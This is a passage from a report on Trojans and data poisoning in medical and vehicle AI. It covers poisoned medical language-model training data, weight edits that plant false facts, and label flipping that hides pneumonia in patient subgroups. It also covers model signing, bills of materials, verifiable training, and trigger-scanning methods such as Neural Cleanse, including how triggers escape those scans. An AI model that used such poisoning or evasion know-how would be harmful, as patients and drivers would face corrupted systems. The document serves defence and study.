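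A trigger can be a pattern of missing measurements rather than part of an image. *Exploiting Missing Value Patterns for a Backdoor Attack on Machine Learning Models* (Joe, Park and colleagues, 2022) describes a Trojan with this kind of trigger, planted in a model that predicts from hospital records whether a patient will die. Hospital records already have many gaps because doctors don't order every test for every patient, so a few more would be hard to recognise as an attack. A check for implausible values would also miss this trigger.

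### Poisoned medical text

Alber and colleagues published *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. According to NYU Langone, the medical centre where the team works, they simulated an attack on the Pile, a popular collection of text for training language models, by adding false medical articles written by AI. Such articles could reach a real collection through ordinary websites, where an attacker can hide text from human visitors but leave it visible to the programs that gather training data.

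Corrupting 0.001% of a medical language model's training data was enough to significantly increase the risk of medically harmful answers. For a model trained on 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words), that is one million tokens. The usual open-source tests for such models didn't reveal the poisoning.

NYU Langone's article also says that the team injected misinformation into popular models such as GPT-4. AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary on a US government patient-safety website, mentions only false information implanted in a training data set. The summary's account is more plausible, because outside researchers can't retrain GPT-4. The study is evidence that the attack can work, but not that anyone has poisoned a commercial medical model.

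The share of 0.001% is about six times what Souly and colleagues needed to make their largest model produce gibberish. Unlike that attack, Alber and colleagues' attack needs no secret trigger, because the false information can surface whenever somebody asks about the subject. This makes it easier to discover if a tester asks about the right subject, but medicine has thousands of subjects and a standard test covers each of them thinly.

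The team also built a checker that compares a model's answers with a database of established medical relationships, such as which drug treats which disease. In a simulation, it caught 91.9% of the harmful content, so about 8% would still have reached the user. Its usefulness in a hospital would also depend on how often it flagged correct advice, since doctors tend to ignore systems that raise too many false alarms.

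An attacker with access to a finished model can change its weights directly instead of poisoning its training data. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* reports that changing 1.1% of a model's weights was enough to plant a false medical fact, while the model still performed well on other biomedical tasks. The researchers confirmed this with 1,025 false statements. Someone could alter a public model this way and re-upload it under a similar name.

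### Why the average hides a small group

A patient's sex or age can also trigger a Trojan. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kulkarni, Chan and colleagues (2024) trained networks to detect signs of pneumonia, using 26,684 chest X-rays. They targeted 17 groups of patients one at a time, defined by sex, age or both, and changed between 5% and 100% of the group's pneumonia labels to "no finding". The networks learned to miss pneumonia in the targeted group.

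The attacker did not alter the images and needed no access to the hospital after training. The effect also appeared on X-rays from two other collections, except when the attack targeted patients under 20, who were absent from those collections. It sometimes spread to similar patients. For example, networks that learned to miss pneumonia in people aged 60 to 80 also did worse on those aged 40 to 60.

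Kulkarni and colleagues call these attacks undetectable because they harm one group without affecting overall performance. Their main measure doesn't fully support this, because the gap it tracks between the group and all patients can widen even if overall performance is also falling. If a network missed most pneumonia in women, its overall results would get noticeably worse. The claim is more convincing for a small group.

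Suppose a hospital tests a network on 10,000 chest X-rays, and 10% of the patients have pneumonia. A clean network finds 90% of the pneumonia cases and clears 95% of the other patients. The Trojan targets a group of 200 patients (2% of the total), 20 of whom have pneumonia, and raises the share of missed cases in that group from 10% to 80%.

| Measure | Clean network | Network with the Trojan |
|---|---|---|
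| Correct results, all patients | 9,450 of 10,000 (94.5%) | 9,436 of 10,000 (94.4%) |
| Pneumonia found, all patients | 900 of 1,000 (90%) | 886 of 1,000 (88.6%) |
| Pneumonia found, targeted group | 18 of 20 (90%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |

The fall in overall accuracy is

g × p × (m₁ − m₀) = 0.02 × 0.10 × (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.0014,

where g is the group's share of all patients, p is the share of the group with pneumonia, and m₀ and m₁ are the shares of cases missed without and with the Trojan. A fall of 0.14 percentage points is well within the margin of error, which for a test of this size is about 0.45 points either way. The fall in pneumonia cases found, 1.4 points, is also within its margin of about 1.9 points. Yet if the network examined a million similar patients a year, it would miss 1,400 more cases of pneumonia.

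The last row of the table reveals the Trojan, because a clean network would almost never miss 16 cases out of 20, but the tester has to check the right group. Dividing the patients by two sexes, five age bands, four types of scanner and ten hospitals gives 400 groups, with an average of 2.5 pneumonia cases in each. A clean network that misses 10% of cases will miss both cases in a group of two about 1% of the time, so if all 400 groups had two cases, about four would look alarming by chance. Testers can collect more images, but an attacker can also choose a narrower group.

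Checking each group won't reveal a Trojan that also needs a trigger missing from the test images, such as the noise pattern in BAPLe.

### How many poisoned scans an attacker needs

*Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) applies research on data poisoning to hospitals through eight hypothetical scenarios. These include a pneumonia detector that fails for certain patients and a manipulated system for allocating donor organs. In another, an attacker pays 200 to 500 people to visit clinics with invented symptoms, so that their records mislead any model later trained on them. The scenarios are based on 41 published studies and the researchers' own judgement. None describes a real incident, and the researchers tested no hospital system. They also relied on judgement to estimate that detection would commonly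 take 6 to 12 months.

The paper claims that an attacker needs about 200 to 400 poisoned images to plant a Trojan in an image network, whether the network learns from 10,000 images or a million. Its only source for this is *BadNets*, the study behind the stop-sign experiment described earlier. Gu and colleagues used handwritten digits and traffic signs, not medical images, and didn't compare training sets of different sizes. Their attack on the digit network worked with 10% of the training images poisoned, which is about 6,000 images.

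Abtahi and colleagues also give a range of 200 to 400 for vision transformers, a newer type of image network. The study they cite for this range is from 2018, about two years before vision transformers were introduced, so it can't have tested them.

The idea that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training data comes from Souly and colleagues' experiments with language models. Abtahi and colleagues extend it to images by pointing out that training repeats each image several times. Over three to five rounds of training, 250 poisoned images provide 750 to 1,250 exposures. But training repeats the clean images just as often, so repetition doesn't explain why a larger number of clean images wouldn't dilute the poison. The claim could still be true for medical scans, but the evidence Abtahi and colleagues cite doesn't establish it.

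### Privacy rules and training across hospitals

Their concerns about detection don't depend on that number. To notice that a network fails for one kind of patient, somebody has to compare many patients' results, often from several hospitals. The US health privacy law HIPAA and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restrict such comparisons. Both allow some processing for security and for running a health service, but Abtahi and colleagues say most institutions avoid large-scale searches of identifiable records for fear of breaking the rules. The researchers describe the obstacles as practical hurdles, not absolute legal barriers.

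Removing personal details from a data set can help the attacker more than the defender. Leaving out age and sex protects patients' identities, but testers can then no longer calculate results for each group. Kulkarni and colleagues point out that a network can often infer age and sex from the X-ray itself. An attacker could therefore use such a network to choose which labels to change. Defenders could use the same method to reconstruct the groups, though with some errors.

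Federated training, in which hospitals send only weight changes to a coordinator, makes inspection even harder. In one of Abtahi and colleagues' examples, 50 hospitals contribute 20,000 images each, and an insider at one hospital adds 250 poisoned images. These make up only 0.025% of all the images but about 1.2% of that hospital's. An inspector who could recognise a poisoned image on sight would need to check about 240 random images from that hospital for a 95% chance of finding one. But only the hospital can do this check, and the insider may be responsible for it.

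The coordinator can look for unusual weight changes instead, but this is difficult because honest hospitals also differ in their patients, equipment and record-keeping. The weight changes can also leak private information. *Recent advances in defending the privacy attacks of large language models* (Aroua, Kammoun and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks that recover training text from such changes. Hospitals can guard against this with encryption that lets the coordinator see only the sum of all the changes, but then the coordinator can't single out a suspicious hospital.

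A more workable check is for each hospital to test the finished network on its own patients and report the number of errors in each group, without sharing any scans. Very small groups remain a problem, because a count of one or two might identify the patients.

Abtahi and colleagues propose running several models from different suppliers and investigating when the models disagree unusually often about one group of patients. However, models built from the same poisoned foundation model might make the same mistake, and nobody has yet tested the proposal in a hospital.

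### Insulin pumps and other devices that act

Established automated insulin systems use conventional control algorithms, which predict glucose from equations or apply fixed rules. Neural networks may replace some of these. *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery* describes a pilot trial in which patients' glucose was in the target range 86.1% of the time with a neural network and 87.5% with an established algorithm. The network needed a sixth of the computation, a considerable advantage in a small, battery-powered device.

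Testing can't cover every input to such a network. The research controller in *A safe-enhanced fully closed-loop artificial pancreas controller based on deep reinforcement learning* calculates the dose from the past hour's glucose readings alone. Sensors commonly report every five minutes, which gives 12 readings an hour. If each reading can take about 360 values, the number of possible sequences is

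360^12 ≈ 5 × 10^30.

Most of these would never occur, because glucose changes gradually. But the rest are still far too many to test, and a Trojan could respond to any of them.

Attacks on the sensor are easier to study. *Toward Trustworthy Diabetes Technologies* describes a test bench that connects real glucose sensors and an open-source insulin controller to a simulated patient. When the researchers fed false data into the system, it delivered more insulin. They attacked the system live, but a Trojan in the sensor's own software could report the same false readings. The controller would be working as designed but acting on false data, as MCAS was on the two Boeing flights.

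In that situation, the wearer's low-glucose alarm probably wouldn't sound, because it relies on the same sensor. A finger-prick test would show the true value, but people who trust their sensor have little reason to do one before they feel ill. By then they may be too confused to help themselves.

The research controller also corrects its doses to keep them within a safe range. If separate software enforces this range, it can reduce the harm from a Trojan in the neural network. It protects less against a false sensor reading, because a dose within the range can still be dangerous for someone whose glucose is already low.

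### US rules, and whether they would have caught the Contec function

Section 524B of the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act sets security requirements for medical devices that contain software and can connect to the internet. It covers applications submitted to the FDA since 29 March 2023. The manufacturer must have a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after sale, including how it will handle reports from outsiders. It must provide "reasonable assurance" that the device is secure, and supply updates. It must give the FDA a software bill of materials (SBOM), a list of the product's software components.

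The FDA's guidance *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* explains what evidence the agency expects. The February 2026 edition brought it into line with a new regulation on manufacturers' quality systems. The guidance recommends that manufacturers analyse possible threats, document how updates reach the device, make the device verify those updates, and commission penetration tests, in which specialists try to break in. A manufacturer that doesn't follow these recommendations has to satisfy the FDA in some other way. The guidance doesn't prescribe a test for Trojans in a network's weights.

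The FDA's guidance on AI-enabled devices was still a draft at the start of 2026. The draft, published in January 2025, lists data poisoning as a threat and recommends that manufacturers describe their training data and report performance for relevant groups of patients. The agency planned to finish the guidance in the fiscal year ending in September 2026.

| Requirement or recommendation | Would it have caught the Contec function? | Could it catch a Trojan in a diagnostic network? |
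|---|---|---|
| SBOM | No, because the function was in Contec's own program | Not from a list of components alone |
| Analysis of threats and updates | Probably, if the manufacturer described the update process honestly | Only if it covers training data and model suppliers |
| Penetration test | Very likely for the patient data, less surely for the update function | Unlikely without the trigger |
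| Procedure for outside reports | Yes, provided that somebody outside found it | Only after someone notices suspicious errors |
| Results for each patient group (draft AI guidance) | No, because the monitor contains no AI | Yes, if the Trojan targets one of the groups tested |

None of these duties applied when the CMS8000 first went on sale. The security firm Claroty was already testing attacks on one in 2022. Section 524B generally applies to an older device only if the manufacturer changes it enough to need a new application.

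If the rules had applied, a penetration test would have been the best chance of finding the problem before sale. The monitor tries to contact an outside address every time it starts, so a tester recording its network traffic should have noticed within minutes. The missing check on update files would also have conflicted with the FDA's recommendations, whether Contec left it out carelessly or on purpose. But manufacturers choose and pay for these tests, and a manufacturer that wanted to hide a function could leave it out of the version it sent to the testers, much as Volkswagen's cars behaved differently in the laboratory. The actual warning came from an outside researcher who examined a monitor and reported what it was doing.

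## Proving where code and models came from

If testers keep a cryptographic hash, a kind of fingerprint, of the software they tested, they can catch a manufacturer that sells a different version. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Changing a single weight in a neural network completely changes the file's hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash.

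A hash alone doesn't show who made a file. An attacker who replaces a model on a website can also replace the hash posted next to it. Digital signatures solve this problem. The publisher keeps a private key secret and gives everyone the matching public key.

1. The publisher calculates the hash of every file in the model and lists the hashes in a manifest.
2. It signs the manifest with its private key.
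3. The customer checks the signature with the public key. The check fails if anyone has altered the manifest or signed it with a different key.
4. The customer recalculates the hashes of the files it received and compares them with the manifest.

If both checks succeed, they prove only that the customer has exactly the files that the holder of the private key signed. If the publisher signs a network with a Trojan in its weights, knowingly or not, the signature is still valid and the customer receives the Trojan.

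### One model's route into a car

Suppose a software firm trains a network to recognise pedestrians, and a carmaker compiles it and installs it through an update. Each step can leave some evidence.

| Step | Evidence | What it proves | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting and labelling data | Signed hash of the data set | The firm received the data that the supplier released | That the images and labels are free of poison |
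| Training | Signed record of the data, code and settings | Who vouches for the record | That the firm used those data and no others |
| Publishing the model | Signature on the model files | The carmaker received what the firm published | That the weights and structure contain no Trojan |
| Compiling it for the chip | Signed build record | Which model and compiler the build service reports using | That the compiler is honest |
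| Updating the car | Signature that the car checks | The update came from someone with the carmaker's key | That the carmaker signed something harmless |
| Starting the car | Hash of the program in storage | The stored program is the approved one | That the chip and the memory are free of tampering |

A medical device follows much the same route, with hospital scans in place of street images.

Attackers can also tamper with a model between steps in the supply chain. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, warns that an insider could alter a model after training and before publication. It recommends signing the model as soon as training ends and again when it is published. Customers should check the signature after downloading the model and, ideally, again just before loading it.

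The coalition distinguishes claims about a file's integrity from claims about its origin or properties. For example, a publisher can sign a statement that a network scored 96% on a test. The signature shows who made the statement, but the customer still has to decide whether to believe it.

### Signing models

A model usually consists of several files, such as the weights and the settings needed to run them. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a common way to sign these files together, published by the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). One signature covers the whole collection, so an attacker can't combine genuine weights from one version with genuine settings from another. The signature is in a separate file and works with any model format.

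Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* demonstrates how to check the signature on dashcamnet, a neural network for dashboard cameras. NVIDIA signs each model just before publishing it, so a model that was tampered with earlier would still get a valid signature. The program that checks signatures is downloaded from PyPI, as the malicious versions of Ultralytics were. NVIDIA recommends checking the program's hash too.

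Other companies have followed. IBM signs the Granite 4.0 models it publishes on Hugging Face. OpenSSF's *Google Secures Machine Learning Models with sigstore* (2025) describes work to add signatures to Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and data. Red Hat released a supported signing tool in June 2026, according to its advisory *RHSA-2026:24483* (2026).

Signing still seems rare. The abstract of *No Unsigned Models in My Cluster*, a DevConf.CZ talk that month (2026), claims that AI models "almost never" get signed and verified. This is the impression of one speaker who works with these tools, not a count. A signature protects a car only if the carmaker checks it and rejects models that fail.

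### Signed updates

Cars and medical devices can check updates in the same way. The manufacturer stores its public key in the device, ideally in memory that an ordinary update can't change. Before installing an update, the device checks the signature and the version number. Without the version check, an attacker could reinstall an old version that has a valid signature and a known flaw.

Uptane, an open framework for vehicle updates, splits signing between two systems. One signs the available software with keys that the manufacturer can keep offline. The other, which is online, signs instructions about which car should install what. A control unit that performs the full check requires both signatures, so an intruder who takes over only the online system can't introduce a new program but may still be able to withhold updates.

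### When the signer is compromised

An attacker with a stolen private key can sign a malicious model, and the model will pass every customer's signature check. The owner can revoke the key after discovering the theft, but a device that rarely goes online may keep accepting its signatures for months.

Sigstore, a signing service that OMS supports, reduces this risk by replacing long-lived keys with certificates that expire quickly. *Sentry* (2025) explains that Sigstore ties each signature to a user's login and records the signature in a log. Publishers can check the log for signatures they didn't make, but an attacker who steals a login can still sign files until somebody notices.

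Attackers who control the build server don't need the signing key. In the SolarWinds attack, discovered in 2020, thousands of organisations installed an update to network-management software that contained a remote-access backdoor. Investigators found that the intruders had inserted their code during the build, and that SolarWinds then signed the result itself. Pearcy (2025), in *OpenSSF Model Signing for Safer AI Supply Chains*, notes that the malicious code went unnoticed for months partly because it had a valid signature. The Coalition for Secure AI cites the attack as an example of what leaked signing keys can lead to, which doesn't match the investigators' findings.

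A carmaker would need different protection in each case. It can keep its private key in tamper-resistant hardware so that nobody can copy it, but that hardware will still sign a malicious program if a compromised build server submits one. Pearcy recommends scanning models as well as signing them. His employer, HiddenLayer, sells a model scanner, but the SolarWinds case supports his argument.

### Bills of materials for software and AI

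When someone discovers a malicious component, manufacturers have to find out which of their products contain it. They can do this by searching a database if they have a software bill of materials (SBOM) for each product, a list of software components that the FDA requires for many medical devices. In July 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies abroad updated their advice on what an SBOM should contain in *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*. The new guidance replaces the US minimum elements from 2021, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials*.

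An ordinary SBOM may list the program that runs a neural network but omit the data that shaped its weights. CISA argued in 2023 that SBOMs should also cover AI models and their data, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026) recounts. The two main formats now allow this. SPDX 3 has sections for AI models and data sets, and CycloneDX has component types for both. Here is an invented and simplified CycloneDX-style entry for the pedestrian network and its data:

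| Field | Model | Data set |
|---|---|---|
| Type | machine-learning-model | data |
| Name and version | pedestrian-detector 4.2 | street-scenes 7 |
| Supplier | Example Vision | Example Vision |
| SHA-256 hash | 9f2c… | 51be… |
| Derived from | public-backbone 1.0 | Fleet recordings and one public collection |
| Labelled by | Not applicable | Example Labelling |

If a researcher finds a Trojan in public-backbone 1.0, the carmaker can look up every network derived from it. The entry doesn't help anyone find the Trojan in the first place.

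The latest government guidance on AI bills of materials came out in May 2026 (G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, 2026). It divides the minimum contents into seven groups: the bill itself, the whole system, models, data sets, infrastructure, security measures and performance. For each data set, the bill should include a hash, the origin, and the methods used to collect, process and label the data. It should also cover labelling tools and the software used to develop a model. A record of that software would have been useful after the Ultralytics compromise, because a training library can affect a network without being installed in the car.

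For infrastructure, the list can link to a separate hardware inventory. It should also state whether its author compiled it before, during or after the build, because a list made from source code alone could miss something added during the build.

The G7's recommendations are voluntary, and authors may enter "unknown" for a model's hash if they don't have the file. The working group says that an SBOM for AI is not sufficient and has to be connected to tools such as vulnerability scanners.

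A bill of materials also doesn't prove that its entries are true. In a proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, Sharif points out that SPDX and CycloneDX record a model's ancestry without cryptographic verification. The G7 recommends that suppliers sign the list, but a dishonest supplier can sign a false one. Bills of materials are therefore most useful against Trojans that an honest supplier received from someone else.

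### Build records and reproducible builds

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a framework for recording how a program was made. At its first build level, the producer provides a record of the source code and the build process. At the second, a hosted build service creates and signs the record. At the third, the service also isolates builds from one another and prevents build steps from accessing the signing key, which makes the record hard to forge.

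Such a record would expose a program built on a private laptop from altered files, but not malicious code in the official source. An attacker who hijacks the project's build process, as happened to Ultralytics, may also obtain a genuine record for a malicious package.

Reproducible builds provide stronger evidence. Developers remove everything that varies between builds, such as the time of day or the order in which the computer reads files. Anyone with the same source code and tools should then get an identical program. If an independent builder gets a different hash, either the build wasn't fully reproducible or somebody tampered with one of the builds. An intruder would have to compromise both builders in the same way to avoid detection.

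The same idea works against code secretly added to a release package. Comparing the XZ Utils package with the public repository could have exposed the script that activated the backdoor. But packages often contain harmless generated files that the repository lacks, so somebody has to examine each difference.

### Wheeler's answer to Thompson

If both builders use the same malicious compiler, their programs will match and both will contain the Trojan. Thompson described such a compiler, which re-inserts a Trojan even when its own source code is clean. *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2010) describes a way to test for this with a second compiler.

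Let A be the suspect compiler, s its supposed source code, and T a different compiler that can compile s. Let c(s, X) be the program that compiler X produces from s.

1. Compile s with A and check that c(s, A) = A. This shows that the build is repeatable, but a compiler with Thompson's Trojan would also pass.
2. Compile s with T to get a new compiler, B = c(s, T). Its bytes will normally differ from A's, because T translates in its own way. But it should behave as s prescribes.
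3. Compile s again, this time with B, to get c(s, B).
4. Compare c(s, B) with A, bit by bit.

If A contains no hidden rules, A and B follow the same instructions, so they produce the same output from the same input. Therefore c(s, B) equals c(s, A), which equals A. If A does contain hidden rules, c(s, B) lacks them because A was not used to make it, so A and c(s, B) differ.

The test assumes that T and the computers don't contain a Trojan that affects this result in the same way as the one in A. T can be slow, or even malicious in some other way. Testers can make the assumption safer by choosing a T from unrelated developers, preferably one written before A existed, and running it on a different type of computer. An attacker would then have had to corrupt both compilers and, if T is older, design its Trojan before A was written.

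A match shows that the source code accurately represents the compiler. The source code may still contain a Trojan, but reviewers now have a chance of finding it by reading the code. A mismatch doesn't prove an attack, since harmless randomness in the build can also cause a mismatch. Wheeler warns that an attacker could add a self-copying Trojan to the source of one release and remove it from the next, so it is safest to repeat the test for every release.

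Few companies would need to run this test themselves. Wheeler suggests that a trusted organisation could run it and publish the hashes of the compilers that pass. The source code could stay confidential, which would make the method usable for a chip maker's proprietary tools.

Compilers for neural networks are usually written in an ordinary programming language, so a carmaker that suspects one contains a Trojan can have it rebuilt from source with a trusted compiler and compare the results. Comparing the output of two different neural-network compilers is less conclusive, because they will produce different programs from the same model even if neither contains a Trojan.

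### Why training is hard to repeat

In principle, a customer could check a trained network by repeating the training and comparing the weights. In practice, even an honest repeat often produces different weights, because computers round numbers and the order of the calculations affects the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. Starting with the largest number gives

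(1.00 + 0.004) + 0.004 → 1.00 + 0.004 → 1.00,

while starting with the two small ones gives

1.00 + (0.004 + 0.004) → 1.00 + 0.008 → 1.01.

Graphics processors (GPUs), the chips used for most training, split long sums into parts and add the parts in an order that depends on the chip. Each training step builds on the weights from the previous one, so tiny rounding differences grow. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) got identical results from repeated runs on one type of GPU, but different weights on different types, even with the same software, data order and random numbers.

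In their solution, the trainer calculates with extra digits and rounds after each operation, so two GPUs usually agree. They can still disagree when a value falls almost exactly between two rounded numbers, so the trainer records which way it rounded in such cases, and an auditor copies those choices. With this method, training runs on three types of NVIDIA GPU produced exactly the same weights.

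The trainer also saves a hash of the weights at regular intervals and combines the hashes in a tree, ending in a single hash that depends on all of them. If the auditor's final hash matches, so does every saved hash. If not, the two parties work down the tree to find the first saved hash that differs, which takes about 17 comparisons for 100,000 hashes. The customer then knows when the trainer departed from the agreed procedure, for instance by adding poisoned images.

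Srivastava and colleagues tested the method on an image network with 23 million weights and a language model with 117 million, both small by current standards. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and auditing 1.3 to 1.7 times. Storage is the bigger obstacle. The image network needed at least 91 megabytes of rounding records per training step, even after compression. At that rate, the full run of about 78,000 steps would need roughly 7 terabytes, for a training set of only 50,000 small images. The researchers leave extending the method to training across many GPUs for future work.

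Other approaches avoid the repeat run. In a zero-knowledge proof, the trainer proves mathematically that it followed the procedure, without revealing the data. Srivastava and colleagues cite a system that needed 22 minutes for one training step on a small image network, compared with 6 seconds for training and auditing with their own method. Some GPUs can run the training in a protected area and sign a statement about what they ran. This method is much faster than a zero-knowledge proof, but it fails if an attacker extracts the signing key from even one GPU.

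A successful audit shows that the trainer followed the agreed procedure, but if the agreed data were already poisoned, the auditor will reproduce the Trojan. The auditor will also reproduce a Trojan inserted by malicious training code such as Flareon, unless they get a clean copy of the library elsewhere. Verifiable training would help most against a dishonest contractor that trains a network on a customer's own checked data.

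### Controls on people

If one employee can approve the training data, start the training run and sign the update without anyone else being involved, that employee can plant a Trojan and release it with a valid signature.

Two-person review requires a second employee to approve each change. It works fairly well for source code, where the reviewer can read what changed. Nobody can read a new set of model weights that way, so for models the second person should approve the data sources, the training code and the final signature. The main drawback is the time it takes. At half an hour each, reviewing 200 changes a week takes 100 hours, the work of two and a half full-time engineers. Tired reviewers may also approve changes without reading them. And a project with one exhausted volunteer, like XZ Utils, has no independent second reviewer.

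Access control limits what each person can reach. A labelling contractor doesn't need the training code, and an engineer who trains networks doesn't need the key that signs updates. A company can also require two or three people to approve each use of that key, but in an emergency, a fix for a dangerous fault may then have to wait until enough of them are available. AI agents need the same limits, since an agent that can both write code and publish it combines two roles that a company would normally separate.

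Vetting is meant to identify dangerous employees beforehand, but because saboteurs are rare, it can flag far more honest people than saboteurs. Suppose one of 10,000 employees is a saboteur, and a check flags 90% of saboteurs and 1% of honest people. It will probably flag the saboteur, but also about 100 honest employees. Acting on every flag would be unfair and expensive, and would discourage people from applying. Vetting also misses anyone an attacker later bribes or threatens, and it rarely extends to the volunteers who write open-source components.

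None of these controls works well when management orders the malicious function. At Volkswagen, a second approver might have approved the defeat device.

### What EU law requires

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks that manipulate the training data or pre-trained components, which the Act calls poisoning. The article doesn't specify a test for Trojans or a particular kind of provenance record.

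These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation, postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by section A of the Act's first annex.

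In the Act as adopted in 2024, section A includes medical devices, so the later date applies to a diagnostic network that needs outside assessment. Cars and aircraft are in section B, so Article 15 doesn't apply to them directly, but the EU has to take the article's requirements into account when it writes new rules for those industries. EASA's proposal on trustworthy AI in aviation is part of that work.

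The Cyber Resilience Act, which mostly applies from 11 December 2027, sets security requirements for products that can connect to a device or network. Manufacturers must, for example, handle vulnerabilities and draw up an SBOM. But Article 2, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter I*, excludes products covered by the EU's medical device regulations or its vehicle safety regulation, and products certified under its aviation regulation. CMS's *Does the EU Cyber Resilience Act apply to your product?* lists a pacemaker, the software in an approved car's control unit, and avionics as examples of excluded products.

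| Product | AI Act, Article 15 | Cyber Resilience Act | Main security rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved car | Not directly | Excluded | UN Regulation 155 |
| Certified aircraft | Not directly | Excluded | EASA's certification rules |
| Medical device with high-risk AI | From 2 August 2028 | Excluded | EU medical device regulations |

These narrow exclusions exist because the industries already have their own security rules. Mondaq's *Exclusions and Transitional Scope under the EU Cyber Resilience Act* explains that a vehicle system is exempt when delivered inside an approved car but not when sold separately. The Act also covers wellness trackers, because they aren't certified medical devices. The aviation exclusion likewise depends on certification, so an uncertified consumer drone would normally have to comply.

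## Scanning a finished model for Trojans, and removing them

Even complete supply-chain records don't show how a model will behave. A carmaker that buys a network to recognise road signs might have the weights and perhaps a few hundred clean images, but not the training data, and not know whether a trigger exists. IARPA built its TrojAI programme around this situation. Reese and colleagues describe two options for the buyer. It can try to detect a Trojan and then decide whether to trust the model, or it can assume there is a Trojan and try to remove it. Detection sometimes misses a Trojan, while removal loses some accuracy, even if the model was clean.

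### Working backwards to the trigger

Trigger inversion is a search for the smallest input change that forces a network to give a particular answer. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) introduced the best-known version, which relies on a Trojan creating a shortcut to that answer. A small yellow square may be enough to make a network with a Trojan read a stop sign as a speed limit sign, whereas someone would have to repaint much of the sign to get the same result from a clean network.

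The scanner tries each possible answer t in turn. It looks for a mask m, which sets how strongly to change each pixel, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely), and a pattern p, which sets the new colours. The changed image is

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · p,

and the scanner adjusts m and p to minimise

Σ ℓ(F(x′), t) + λ‖m‖.

The sum covers the buyer's clean images and gets smaller as more of them produce the answer t. The size of the mask, ‖m‖, is the total of its values, and λ sets how strongly the search favors a small mask. The search works like training, but adjusts the mask and pattern instead of the weights. *Poison-then-Hide* allowed Neural Cleanse up to 300 adjustments per answer, so a network with 1,000 possible answers could need 300,000.

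The scanner then checks whether one mask is much smaller than the rest. Here is an invented example with nine kinds of sign, in images of 1,024 pixels.

| Answer | Mask size (pixels) | Distance from the median |
|---|---|---|
| Speed limit | 12 | 84 |
| School | 84 | 12 |
| No entry | 88 | 8 |
| Pedestrian crossing | 92 | 4 |
| Stop | 96 | 0 |
| Roundabout | 100 | 4 |
| Give way | 104 | 8 |
| Priority road | 110 | 14 |
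| No overtaking | 116 | 20 |

The median mask size is 96 pixels, and the median distance from it is 8. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) explains how Neural Cleanse turns such numbers into an anomaly index:

anomaly index = 84 / (1.4826 × 8) ≈ 7.1.

The constant 1.4826 turns the median distance into an estimate of the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, for values that follow a bell curve. An index above 2 counts as a sign of a Trojan. The speed limit sign's index is far above 2, while the index of the school sign, which has the next smallest mask, is only 1.0.

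*Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* (2021) equates an index above 2 with 95% confidence that the model has a backdoor. That confidence seems too high for a network with many possible answers. If the mask sizes of a clean network followed a bell curve, each would have about a 2.3% chance of falling that far below the median. If the sizes were also independent, a clean network that recognizes 43 kinds of sign would have a 1 − 0.977^43, or about 63%, chance of at least one false alarm. Real mask sizes may not meet these assumptions, so a buyer should set the threshold by scanning networks that it knows to be clean.

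The test also depends on the trigger being small. If the attacker's trigger needed 80 pixels instead of 12, the index would be only 1.3 and the scan would find nothing. According to *Watch Out! Simple Horizontal Class Backdoor Can Trivially Evade Defense* (2023), Neural Cleanse relies on the trigger working on every image, whatever the image shows. The TrojAI organisers also planted triggers that worked only on one kind of sign, in one position or in one colour. Other triggers changed the colours of the whole picture, like a photo filter, so there was no small patch to find. *Pick your Poison* (2023) points out that even with a small patch, the search can settle on a poor solution and miss the real trigger.

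The result of a scan can also depend on which version of the network is scanned. *Quantization Backdoors* describes a Trojan that stays dormant until an engineer converts the network to the less precise numbers that many small devices use. Before conversion, the anomaly index stayed below 2 whenever the scan gave stable results. After conversion, it was above 2 in four combinations of network and data set. A carmaker should therefore scan the converted network as well as the original. Scanning the model alone can't reveal a Trojan that needs an altered chip, as HAMLOCK does. A network with many subnetworks, like VillainNet's, needs a separate scan for each one.

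### Statistical traces in the weights

Weight analysis looks for signs of a Trojan in the model's weights instead of searching for the trigger. The defender collects reference models, some clean and some with Trojans, and calculates summary figures for each layer, such as the largest weight, the average and the spread. An ordinary classifier then learns which combinations of figures are typical of Trojans. The method needs no images and can be fast. One team analysed all the networks in a TrojAI round in about ten minutes.

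A simpler version treats every weight as a separate piece of evidence. If θ is the list of a model's weights, the estimated probability of a Trojan is

P(Trojan) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·θ + b))),

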